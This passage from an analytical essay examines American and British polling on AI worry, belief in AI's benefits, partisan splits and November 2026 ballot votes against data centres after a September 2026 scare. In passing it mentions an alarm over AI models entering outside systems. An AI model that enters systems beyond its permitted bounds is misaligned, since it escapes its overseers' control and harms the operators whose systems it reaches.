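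Panellists at the Dublin conference that Bracy covered, held some weeks before the disclosures, discussed what sort of shock might bring more regulation. Simon MacDougall, a privacy specialist, said the biggest event does not always lead to regulation, and that timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine matter too. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University thought further incidents involving children would lead to more rules, because society tolerates so little harm to them. American events since then fit MacDougall's remark well. The warnings came weeks before an election, when Congress had little time to pass new laws and a president who opposed such laws could wait for the recess.

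### Did the worry last?

The framework also implies that worry falls when coverage falls, while a loss of belief in a technology's benefits lasts. Worry about AI did rise. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in Britain too.

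Belief in the benefits hardly changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which it described as little changed from March. Opinion had already worsened before then. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, a result Semafor had reported by 29 July.

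The same series suggests that lost belief in benefits can return. The share was 40% in 2023, the year of the open letter calling for a pause, and fell to 31% before rising again. In the meantime, many people had started using AI themselves, which European shoppers never did with GM food. The scare of September 2026 raised worry about the future of AI without making people think much worse of the AI they already had.

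It is harder to tell whether the worry has since fallen, because none of these polls repeated its September question in November. Polls about priorities suggest that AI never displaced ordinary concerns. By early October, the share of Americans naming inflation as their most important issue had reached a new high (YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026)). On 29 October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. Senator Bernie Sanders has said that AI became a major campaign issue all over the country, which is consistent with these polls if candidates emphasized AI more than voters did.

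This gap between worry and priority probably explains why strong support for rules had so little effect. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Politicians risk little by ignoring a view that most people hold but few put first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research finding that elites and institutions, more than popular demand, decide policy on subjects the public ranks low. It also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

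Worry about AI has also become partisan. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, and by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). The split began before Trump called the danger a hoax, so his remark cannot explain all of it. The split will make it harder to find 60 votes in the Senate for stricter rules. The two parties' supporters may be hearing the same warnings from very different sources.

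### The votes against data centres

The ripple-effect prediction is that restrictions spread from the source of alarm to related targets. The elections of 3 November seem at first to confirm this. Voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). They sided against the data centres on nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. If votes on data centres count as AI policy, they produced the strictest new American AI rules of the period.

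It is doubtful that AI's dangers drove the votes against data centres. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Opposition was also about as high before the alarm over models entering outside systems. About seven in ten Americans opposed a nearby data centre in Gallup's May poll, and 72% did in a separate poll that EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on the eve of the vote. If the alarm had turned people against data centres, opposition would probably have risen between May and November. The polls come from different organisations, so only a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

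The AI boom did cause these disputes in another sense, since companies would not be building so many data centres without it, so the votes were a reaction to a local harm from AI. Some voters may also have used the only available ballot question to express a general dislike of AI. The British trial in which environmental damage moved people to act far more than extinction did is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with voters simply disliking higher electricity bills.
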